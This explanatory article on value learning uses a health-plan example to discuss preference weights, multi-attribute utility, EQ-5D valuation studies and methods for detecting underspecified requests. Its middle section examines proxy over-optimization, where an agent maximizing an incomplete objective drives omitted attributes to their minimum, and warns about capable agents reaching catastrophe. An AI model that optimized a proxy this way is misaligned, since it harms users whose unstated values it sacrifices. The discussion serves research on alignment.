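# Value learning and clarifying questions: how an AI agent can find out what a person means by a goal with several dimensions

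## What the agent has to find out when someone asks for better health

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from evidence, such as their choices and their answers to questions, instead of having its designers write it in by hand. An AI agent, which carries out tasks for a person using tools such as a browser, a calendar or a payment account, can need value learning even for ordinary work. People usually describe the task in a sentence or two, often naming a goal with several parts that compete for the same time and money. To act well, the agent has to find out which parts matter to the person, and how much.

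Suppose a user tells an agent that can draw up a programme, book classes and order equipment, "Help me get healthier." One person who asks for this lost a parent to a heart attack and wants to lower the odds of having one. Another has slept badly for a year and feels low. A third can no longer climb the stairs without knee pain. All three would call their goal "getting healthier", but a running schedule that suits the first person may do little for the second person's sleep and may make the third person's knee worse. The agent cannot tell from the request alone which of these people it is helping.

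### Instruction, intent and values

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an agent could aim at: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's objective interests, and moral values. These can differ when a user asks for better health. The instruction is only to improve her health, but she may intend to sleep through the night. A run of cancelled gym sessions might suggest that she prefers to keep her evenings free, while seeing her blood pressure readings might change what she asks for. A doctor might think that giving up smoking, which she has not mentioned, is in her interests.

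"Intent" here means what a person wants from a particular request, including unstated conditions (such as no sessions at six in the morning and nothing that costs half her salary). Gabriel points out that an agent may need to understand a person's preferences and values to understand her intent at all. For example, "healthier" means "better" by some standard that the user has not stated.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that AI models should be aligned with values rather than with their operators' intent. They argue that systems which simply do what their operators intend will cause harm, because some operators mean harm and because competition can make a harmless aim damaging, as when a model that faithfully wins votes for one party degrades public debate. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values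 as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough to talk in, but only the intimacy counts as a value. The objection to following intent has less force for a personal health plan, because the person who asks also lives with the result. But their point that the operator may not yet know everything important in the situation still applies.

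McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of "value alignment" were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Because writers in this area use the same words for different things, two more terms need defining here. An underspecified request fits several intents that call for different actions. If every plausible intent led to the same plan, the vagueness would be harmless. A clarifying question is one the agent asks before it acts, to learn which intent is right.

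Developers already expect their products to ask such questions. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." It tells the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. The desktop case is easier than the health case in one respect. A better guess would have avoided the damage, because nearly everyone who makes that request wants the files kept, whereas no single reading of "healthier" is so widely shared.

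### Dimensions, weights and a worked example

A dimension is one of the separate things that make an outcome better or worse for a person, such as pain or mood within health. Its weight is how much it counts for that person compared with the other dimensions. Both terms come from decision analysis, the study of how to structure hard choices. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, splits a decision into an impact model, which predicts the results of each option, and a preference model, which rates how good those results are. An agent may have an excellent impact model of exercise and sleep, better than the user's own, and still be unable to choose for her because it lacks her preference model.

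The simplest preference model is a weighted sum:

U = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are an option's scores on the n dimensions, w₁ to wₙ are the person's weights, which add up to 1, and U is the option's overall rating. A rule that rates each outcome with a number is called a reward function in machine learning and a utility function in decision theory.

Suppose the agent has narrowed the options to three plans and scores each from 0 to 10 on heart risk, on mood and sleep, and on mobility and pain. A 10 is the best result that any plan within the user's reach could bring, and a 0 is the worst. Endurance training scores (9, 3, 2). A sleep and stress programme scores (3, 9, 4). A gentle strength and pain programme scores (4, 4, 9). No plan matches or beats the others on every dimension, so the agent can't tell which is best without knowing how much weight the user gives each dimension.

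Suppose also that users come in three types. The heart-first user has weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the mood-first user (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the mobility-first user (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The agent does not know the user's type, but from past users it gives the three types probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These probabilities are its belief. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* describes Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal for this kind of agent, which starts with a pool of possible utility functions, gives each a probability based on what it has observed, and rates actions by their expected value across the pool.

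| Plan | Heart-first (0.5) | Mood-first (0.3) | Mobility-first (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance training | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.46 |
| Sleep and stress programme | 3.7 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 5.10 |
| Gentle strength and pain programme | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 5.20 |

The first entry, for instance, is 0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.7. The expected utility of endurance training is 0.5 × 7.7 + 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 5.46. An agent that has to choose now and maximizes expected utility should choose endurance training.

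That choice is correct given the belief, but it is the worst of the three plans for the half of users who are not heart-first. A mood-first user gets 3.5 instead of 7.9, and a mobility-first user gets 2.8 instead of 8.0. The lead is also fragile. If the agent moved four percentage points of probability from heart-first to mobility-first, the gentle programme would come out ahead, by 5.34 to 5.26. A cautious agent might prefer the gentle programme anyway, since it never falls below 4.5, but it is the best plan for only one user in five.

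Because the model is a plain sum, the agent would reach the same ranking by averaging the weights of the three types, which gives (0.45, 0.31, 0.24), and scoring the plans for that average person, who matches none of the types in the example. Much the same thing happens when developers train a language model on the pooled judgements of many people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward function fitted to both rates the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user. If the health agent keeps the three types separate in its belief, it can recognise that the right plan depends on a fact it lacks, which gives it a reason to ask, and it can calculate how much an answer would improve its choice.

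### When a weighted sum is a fair model

Adding up weighted scores is convenient, and it is not always legitimate. Keeney states conditions under which it can be. A pair of dimensions is preferentially independent of the rest if the rate at which a person would trade one for the other stays the same whatever the levels of the rest. In the example, the amount of heart protection a user would give up for a point of mood must not depend on how much pain she is in. A dimension is utility independent if her attitude to gambles on it does not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more dimensions, if one of them is utility independent and forms a preferentially independent pair with each of the others, then her utility function must take one of two forms. One is the weighted sum. The other is a product, which for three dimensions, with scores and utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1,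 reads:

1 + kU = (1 + kw₁s₁)(1 + kw₂s₂)(1 + kw₃s₃)

The constant k represents how the dimensions interact, and in this form the weights no longer add up to 1. The agent needs something like the product to model a person for whom constant pain would spoil the benefit of good sleep. Keeney thinks either form may be a good approximation even where the conditions do not hold exactly. That seems reasonable for choosing among three exercise plans, but less so for deciding whether to have surgery.

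The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) advises analysts to watch for people who hesitate to state a preference because "it depends" on some other criterion, since a simple sum of scores may then misrepresent what they want. An agent that hears "it depends how bad my knee gets" should treat this as information about the shape of the person's utility function rather than as a failure to answer.

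The same guide warns against asking people how important each criterion is and using their replies as weights, a mistake that a conversational agent could easily make. A weight only has meaning relative to a range of outcomes. A user may sincerely say that her heart is the most important part of her health, but if her heart risk is already low and no plan could change it much, it should get a small weight in this decision. The guide instead recommends "swing weighting", in which people compare the swing from worst to best on one criterion with the swing on another. The health agent would ask whether the user would rather go from the worst to the best sleep that the available plans could give her, or from the worst to the best knee health.

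The expected utilities in the table also rest on the assumption that a point of utility counts the same for every type of user. The example applies this assumption by giving every type weights that add up to 1 and the same 0-to-10 scales. This is a convention, and a different one could change which plan has the highest expected utility.

### One person's request or the whole of human values

*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system maximising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah treats this as a question of definition and so allows unlimited computing power and data, including the reactions of people placed in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives so far. Narrow value learning aims only at behaviour that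 a person wants within some domain, which may be small, such as the food they like, or very large, such as their life goals. A request for better health falls somewhere between these two domains. The concern here is narrow value learning, specifically what one person wants from one task.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides value learning into identifying the values relevant to a decision, estimating a person's preferences over them, and aggregating the value systems of different people. An agent with a single user can skip the aggregation, but it still has to find which dimensions of health are relevant and then how much weight the user gives each one.

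The line between narrow and ambitious may not hold. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer, and observes that the goal as stated does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. By this argument, even a simple task requires detailed knowledge of what people value. How far that applies to a health assistant depends on what it can do. An assistant that can spend the user's money and write to her employer has many more ways to harm the rest of her life than one that can only suggest a weekly plan.

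The weights within a task are also connected to the person's other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a person's values are linked, because people want many things for the sake of other things, and that a system can therefore infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. An agent that knows the user cares deeply about her garden has grounds to raise its estimate of how much she cares about her knees, even without a full understanding of her life.

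### Three lines of work

The methods come from fields that for a long time had little contact with one another. Decision analysts studied trade-offs long before machine learning researchers did. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) frames the basic question as how much of one objective a person would give up to gain a fixed amount of another. Analysts find the answers by interviewing people, which is known as preference elicitation. Keeney describes an early study of where to put nuclear power plants on the New England coast, in which the analyst built separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups. Robotics researchers started from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000, a system watches someone act and infers a reward function that would explain the actions. Gabriel gives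 the example of a robotic arm that learns a task from a human expert. Later work on assistance games made the human an active partner. A third approach came with language-model assistants. Leike and colleagues' *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a user's intentions from the user's evaluations of outcomes, on the assumption that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it.

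In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) apply the weighted sum to language models. They model each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions, which they learn from many people's choices between pairs of responses. They then estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 such choices, whereas training a separate reward model for that user would typically take thousands. In a test with real users, people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

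Unlike the dimensions in the health example, their base functions are not named in advance, and the data do not determine them uniquely. Shenfeld and colleagues note that one can mix the base functions together, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions. Such a system can estimate which of two replies a user will like, but its dimensions need not correspond to anything she would recognise as sleep or pain. It therefore cannot ask her about the dimensions by name and has to learn her weights by showing her pairs of responses.

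## What goes wrong when a dimension is left out

Suppose the agent in the health example scores the three plans on heart risk alone, leaving out mood, sleep, mobility and pain. Endurance training scores highest by a wide margin, and the mobility-first user gets 2.8 where 8.0 was possible. The agent would not notice the mistake, because the plan does well on the only dimension it measures.

Heart risk is a proxy here, a simpler goal that the agent pursues in place of what the person wants. The harm from such a proxy depends on whether real people differ as much as the three invented users do, and on how strongly the agent can optimize the proxy.

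### How people weigh the dimensions of health

Health economists compare treatments that do different kinds of good, so they split health into dimensions. One of their most widely used questionnaires, the EQ-5D-5L, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The respondent marks one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. That gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states, from 11111 (no problems on any dimension) to 55555 (the worst level on every dimension).

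A "value set" converts each health state into one number. As *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* explains, 1 stands for full health, 0 for being dead, and negative numbers for states that people consider worse than being dead. Researchers get these numbers by interviewing members of the public, usually with a method called time trade-off. The interviewer asks someone to compare ten years in a state, such as severe pain with no other problem, with a shorter life in full health, and varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If the person finds seven healthy years as good as ten years in severe pain, the value of that state is 0.7.

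A person who would rather be dead than live in the state has no years to trade, so the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. If the person finds four healthy years as good as all twenty, the state's value is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6.

Nobody could value 3,125 states this way, so Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, calculated the values with a model. They fitted its 20 parameters to answers from 996 people in England, who each completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices between health states. The two dimensions with the most weight were pain and anxiety or depression.

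Other populations weigh the dimensions differently. *Do health preferences differ among Asian populations?* compares eleven valuation studies and finds no single Asian pattern, although mobility came first everywhere except Vietnam. *Describing the health-related quality of life of Māori adults* reports that Māori adults in New Zealand gave the five dimensions nearly equal weights, from 0.184 for usual activities to 0.211 for anxiety or depression. Weights may also change over time. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, argued in a 2026 consultation that people's views of what matters in health have probably changed since the 1990s, when researchers built the older UK value set. NICE adopted a new UK set in August 2026. It draws on interviews with 1,200 adults and gives relatively more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities, as *EQ-5D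 population norms for England* reports.

These averages can hide a sharp split between people. *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* describes a study that asked about 60 people whether they would rather be dead than in state 55555. About 38% said they would, and the other 62% preferred the state or were indifferent. The state's average value was 0.05, almost the same as being dead, but the two groups' answers differed markedly. A health ministry setting one budget for everyone may need that average, but an agent with a single user should treat it as a starting guess at most.

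Rankings of broader outcomes show the same disagreement. Fried and colleagues (2011) asked 357 people at three senior centres and an assisted living facility in the United States to score four outcomes from 0 to 100. *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians* (Sathanapally, Sidhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that 75.6% put maintaining independence first, 11.2% staying alive, 7.3% relief from pain and 5.9% relief from other symptoms. An agent that assumed staying alive was each person's top priority would have been wrong about almost nine in ten of them.

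Assuming that everyone puts independence first would be just as risky. In a companion study of 81 older people with high blood pressure and a risk of falls, only 42% did. For *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions*, Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,454 people in England aged 45 and over. Among the 884 who gave a complete ranking without ties, 44% put staying alive first and 33% put independence first. People with chronic pain or a musculoskeletal condition were more likely than others to put pain relief first.

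The other 64% gave two outcomes the same score or left one blank. Across the whole sample, the median scores for the four outcomes were 98, 97, 92 and 87 out of 100. People tend to rate everything as important when they can, which is another reason for an agent to ask about trade-offs rather than importance.

Doctors' priorities are a poor substitute for patients' own. In the 2020 review, Sathanapally and colleagues found that patients set their priorities mainly by their experience of illness, while clinicians concentrated on longer-term risks. Two of the reviewed studies measured agreement between patients and their doctors at 0.18 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. An agent that learned about health mainly from clinical guidelines could easily end up with something like the heart-risk proxy.

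### Why pushing on an incomplete goal can make things worse

The agent can do only limited damage when it has just three plans to choose from. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that can keep optimizing. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so not every combination is feasible. The agent receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

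Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards these two, utility rises to a peak of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who checked halfway would have seen utility rising and concluded that the proxy was working well.

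Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled yet.

The minimum might be tolerable, but their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Suppose that the set of feasible states that give the person at least some level of utility u is compact, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. One state in the set must then have the highest proxy score. If an omitted attribute still has room to fall in that state, the agent can take a little from it and add to an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state is feasible and has a higher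 proxy score than anything in the set, so it must give the person less than u. An agent that keeps raising the proxy until it reaches its limit therefore ends up below u. Because u could be any level, however low, there is no limit to how badly the person can do if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

The compactness condition is easier to meet than it may sound. It holds, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. For instance, a twentieth hour of weekly training plausibly helps the heart less than the second hour, and causes more lost sleep and knee pain.

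### When an omission does little harm

The theorem applies only when resources are scarce, the omitted attributes can fall a long way, the proxy never changes and the agent optimises to the limit. Otherwise, leaving something out may do little or no harm. If every available plan has the same effect on a dimension, dropping it cannot change how the plans rank. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent can keep the omitted attributes constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in the person's utility, though they admit that it is hard to build an agent that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of things. An agent that makes only small changes may stop while the proxy and the person's utility are still rising together, as they often do at first. For example, the first few walks may help the heart, mood and knees of someone who sits all day.

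The health agent's scores cannot fall below 0, which limits the harm its mistake can do. An agent comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions as it controls more of the user's money and time.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the designer forgot an attribute. They study fixed proxies that score outcomes rather than actions, and give conditions under which almost any such proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To prevent this through the proxy alone, the designer would have to specify far more about what people want than is practical. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Their agent knows its environment and maximises its proxy exactly, which no current assistant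 does, so the result is better read as a warning about increasingly capable agents than as a forecast for today's products.

Adding more items to the proxy does not always fix the problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy attaches even a small reward to something that is only a means to the real goal, and the policy that scores highest on that proxy stays at the means forever. A health agent that rewarded gym visits for their own sake might fill the week with them whether or not they made the user healthier.

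### Updating the proxy

As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees very little, because if the agent might ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain elsewhere, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy's value.

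The method uses an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much the person's utility would currently change per unit of resources spent on that attribute. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, then for small enough changes, an efficient agent that raises the proxy also raises utility. The sensitivities change as the world changes, so the person gives the agent a new proxy. In the health example, the agent might work on heart risk for a month. If the user's knee then hurts enough that she cares more about mobility, the agent switches to that.

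Repeating this steadily improves the outcome but doesn't necessarily reach the best one. To guarantee the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have the agent hold the omitted attributes constant, while the proxy at each step includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes.

The argument for interaction is convincing but limited, because interaction requires a lot of the person. She has to see the state of every attribute and know which ones matter most to her at that moment. A user whose sleep gradually worsens may not notice the change or its cause. The agent also has to work slowly enough for the person to react, and must not obstruct her when she changes its goal.

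### Ways of combining dimensions

Even when the agent knows all the dimensions, it still needs a rule for combining them. The weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Suppose a fourth plan, a mixed programme, scores (5, 5, 5) on heart risk, on mood and sleep, and on mobility and pain. Each of the three original plans scores below 5 on at least one dimension. But no set of weights gives the mixed programme the highest total. The original plans average about (5.3, 5.3, 5), so at least one of them always scores higher. A user who wants to be reasonably well in every respect might prefer the mixed programme, but the agent would never recommend it.

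A minimum threshold deals with this directly. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* mentions a version in which an agent must reach a set minimum on one objective while maximising another. The health agent could require at least 4 for mobility and pain, then choose the best remaining plan for the heart. Thresholds suit requests such as "nothing that makes my knee worse." Their weakness is the sharp cutoff, which rejects a plan that scores 3.9 for mobility even if it is excellent for everything else.

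Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, ranks plans by the most important dimension and uses the next one only to break ties. When scores are finely graded, ties are rare, so the lower dimensions almost never affect the ranking. Few people who say their heart "comes first" mean that they would accept constant pain for a tiny reduction in risk.

The agent can also compare plans without combining the dimensions. It can discard a plan if another plan is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The remaining plans are called undominated, or Pareto-optimal.

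| Rule | What the user specifies | Result with four plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | Gentle strength and pain programme |
| Minimum threshold | At least 4 for mobility and pain, then the best for the heart | Mixed programme |
| Strict priority | Heart first, then mobility, then mood | Endurance training |
| Undominated set | Nothing | All four remain |

In the last row, nothing is asked for, so the agent has ruled out no plans and must still choose one or let the user choose.

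### Whether one number is enough

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system should have a single reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising one numerical reward could account for all of intelligence. They say that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that a method for the general problem will also solve special cases.

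Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, had already argued that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all require decisions based on several factors that may conflict. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver's group. They prefer a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective, because a linear weighting can never select some of the best compromises, such as the mixed programme above, and a scalar cannot represent strict priority of one objective over another. They also reverse the group's argument about generality, since a single reward is the special case of a vector with one entry.

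Much of this counts against weighted sums rather than against single numbers. An agent that rated each plan by its lowest score would still be using a single number, and it would pick the mixed programme. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences between gambles if those preferences are complete and meet a few conditions of consistency and continuity. Strict priority fails the continuity condition, but when plans have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 rank them exactly as strict priority would. Single numbers are harder to use for tasks that unfold over months, because reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards step by step, and the lowest score over a whole programme is not a sum of daily rewards.

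Vamplew and colleagues are more persuasive about an agent that does not yet know the trade-offs, or whose user may change her mind. If the agent has learned about each objective separately, it can adjust almost at once when the weights change. It can also tell the user which trade-off led to a decision, and hand the decision back to a person when it recognises that it is unsure about a trade-off. An agent that has kept only a total score lacks the information it would need to ask a useful question about sleep or pain.

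Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single objective is dangerous. Silver's group imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and so develops tools, technologies and even a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment of an AI that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The danger is real, but having several objectives is not enough to remove it, because the omitted-attribute theorem still applies to a proxy with ninety-nine attributes if the person cares about a hundred.

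Developers of language models face the same choice. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, observe that most training pipelines combine different signals into one objective. They trained a model with separate outputs for separate objectives, so that users can set the weights when they use it, and report that it improved in mathematics, human values and tutoring together, with limited interference between them. But when objectives pull a model's parameters in opposite directions, there may be no update that improves all of them (*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, 2026), and someone still has to decide which objective gives way.

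### Values that may not share a scale

All of these methods assume that the person has a definite trade-off to discover, which some philosophers doubt. Suppose a user cannot say whether she would prefer an extra year of life or another year in her own home. If she valued them equally, adding a week to the extra year of life should make her prefer it, but often it would not. In that case neither option is better and they are not equal either, a relation that Ruth Chang calls being "on a par" in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Giving each option a single number cannot represent this relation, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

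One reply is that the user has a preference but is unsure what it is. Another is that she will eventually have to choose, and her choice will imply a rate of exchange between the dimensions. Time trade-off interviews rely on something like this, since the interviewer keeps varying the offer until the respondent settles on an answer. But a person pressed for an answer may form a preference only because she was asked. The tied scores in the survey don't settle the issue, because a tie could mean equal importance, incomparable values or a wish to finish the form.

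An agent can often act well without resolving this. It can prefer one plan to another only if that plan is better under every set of weights the user would accept. Suppose she is sure that mobility and pain count for more than half of the total, but will not say how heart risk compares with mood. The gentle programme then beats the other three plans whatever the remaining weights are, so the agent does not need to press her for a comparison she cannot make.

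## How an agent can notice that a request leaves dimensions open

The user in the health example could settle much of the agent's uncertainty in a sentence or two, but the agent must first notice that it has something to ask. It can look for gaps in the request, the options, the user's behaviour, the situation for which she set the goal, or her comments on concrete examples.

| Method | What the agent starts from | What it gets |
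|---|---|---|
| Sampling readings | The request | A measure of how much the plausible readings disagree |
| Listing dimensions | The options and what the user has said | Dimensions that could change the choice and that she has not mentioned |
| Checking the fit | The user's choices or corrections | A warning that no listed dimension explains them |
| Inverse reward design | The stated goal and the situation its author had in mind | Features on which the goal gives no guidance |
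| Dialogue about examples | The user's comments on concrete cases | Her own definition of the concept |

### Sampling several readings of the request

A language model can simulate several people who might have sent the same request. If these simulated users want different things, the request may be underspecified.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, have the model write one clarifying question and then answer it ten times in the role of the user. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the share of answers in each group becomes the estimated probability of that intent. The output is the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups:

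H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

For the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the health agent drafts the question "What would you most like to improve?" and five simulated users name their heart, three their mood and two their mobility, the entropy is 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three groups.

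The method targets uncertainty about what the user wants, not about facts. A model may give ten different answers to a clear question because it lacks the relevant facts, and the user cannot help with that.

Zhang and Choi tested the method on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was the best of four methods in four of the six combinations of task and model, but its AUROC scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 means the method ranks every case that clarification would improve above every case that it would not. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so we can infer little from these scores about current systems.

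The method has two weaknesses that apply to newer and older models alike. It can only find interpretations that the model produces, so if all ten simulated users want to lose weight, the entropy is zero and the agent asks nothing. It also relies on a single drafted question. If that question is about how many days a week the user can train, the answers may agree even though the agent still doesn't know whether the user wants a healthier heart or better sleep.

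The agent can instead compare the actions that different readings lead to. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this for programming. A request to "sort a list of elements", for example, leaves open whether the order should be ascending or descending. The system samples several programs for the same request, runs them on the same test inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, it groups the programs by what they do, takes one from each group and has a language model write questions about the differences. For the sorting request, it asked one question, about the order. Another tool, GPT-Engineer, asks questions about every request. It asked five about this one, including which programming language to use, although that was already clear from the request.

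Mu and colleagues' system flagged 140 of 427 problems as ambiguous. With ten people answering its questions, GPT-4 solved 80.8% of the problems, up from 71.0%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-Engineer. But the people who answered could see test cases with the correct outputs, so they always knew what the request was supposed to mean. Someone who asks for better health has no test cases to consult. Later benchmarks such as Ambig-SWE test coding agents on larger underspecified tasks.

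This comparison fits the definition of an underspecified request well, because it ignores readings that lead to the same action. However, the agent needs outputs it can run and compare. A health agent cannot run an exercise plan, but it can draft one for each reading and compare the plans' predicted effects on heart, mood and knees.

Programs can also disagree because one of them contains a mistake. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate this kind of uncertainty from ambiguity. A language model first writes several clarifications of a request. For "Who is the president of this country?", one of them might be that "this country" means the United States. The model then answers each clarified version several times, and the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

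H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

X is the request, C the clarification and Y the answer. The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The first term on the right, the mutual information, measures ambiguity by how much the answers depend on which clarification the model received. The last term is the average entropy of the answers to each clarified request, which Hou and colleagues attribute mostly to the model's lack of knowledge.

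Suppose the health agent thinks "healthier" is equally likely to mean a stronger heart or better sleep, and half of its pooled answers recommend endurance training while the other half recommend the sleep programme. The total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the agent always recommends endurance training under the heart reading and the sleep programme under the sleep reading, the whole bit comes from ambiguity in the request, which the user can resolve. If it recommends each plan half the time under both readings, the whole bit is uncertainty about what the plans do, and the agent should look for better evidence instead of asking her.

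Hou and colleagues used the first term to identify ambiguous questions in a standard test set. With GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, their method reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with about 0.55 for the alternatives. When they supplied the correct clarifications by hand, the score rose to 0.90, so much of the error came from generated clarifications that missed the right readings. Better models should generate more of these readings, but no model's list is guaranteed to be complete.

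An agent doesn't need to list every possible meaning of a request. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) observes that evaluations largely measure how many of the possible interpretations a model covers, which is a poor measure when the user resolves the ambiguity in conversation. It also warns that clarification can lead to long and frustrating exchanges. A health agent that finds twenty meanings of "healthier" needs to raise only those that would change the plan.

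### Listing the dimensions on which the options differ

The agent can also start from the available plans, by having a language model list every way they differ and then marking the items the user has not mentioned. If she writes "Help me get healthier, I've been sleeping badly," she has told the agent that sleep matters, but heart risk, knee pain, cost and session times remain open.

Such a list can grow too long to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a language model to shorten it. Their robot carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and GPT-5.2 judges which of eight features most people would consider necessary for doing this safely and well. For example, distance to a laptop should stay on the list, but a fork on the table should not. The user then has fewer questions to answer, but the method removes a dimension that only an unusual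 user cares about.

It is less clear what the agent should conclude when a user leaves something out. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats unmentioned features as irrelevant. If someone says she prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, the method infers that weight did not matter. It then creates an extra training example in which the two mushrooms swap weights and her preference stays the same. The method needed fewer comparisons to learn people's preferences than one that used only their choices.

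That inference is reasonable when a person is looking at two mushrooms and has just been asked which features mattered. It is much weaker for an opening request, because someone who types "help me get healthier" has not seen the plans and may not know that one of them is hard on the knees.

Merker and colleagues treat the gap as an open question. When people show the robot how to carry the cup, they concentrate on keeping it upright and may pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were too busy to attend to it. Merker and colleagues express this problem in a formula for the probability of a demonstration τ:

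P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i in the demonstration, θᵢ is the weight the person gives that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently she attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, the term for that feature disappears whatever its weight, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about that weight.

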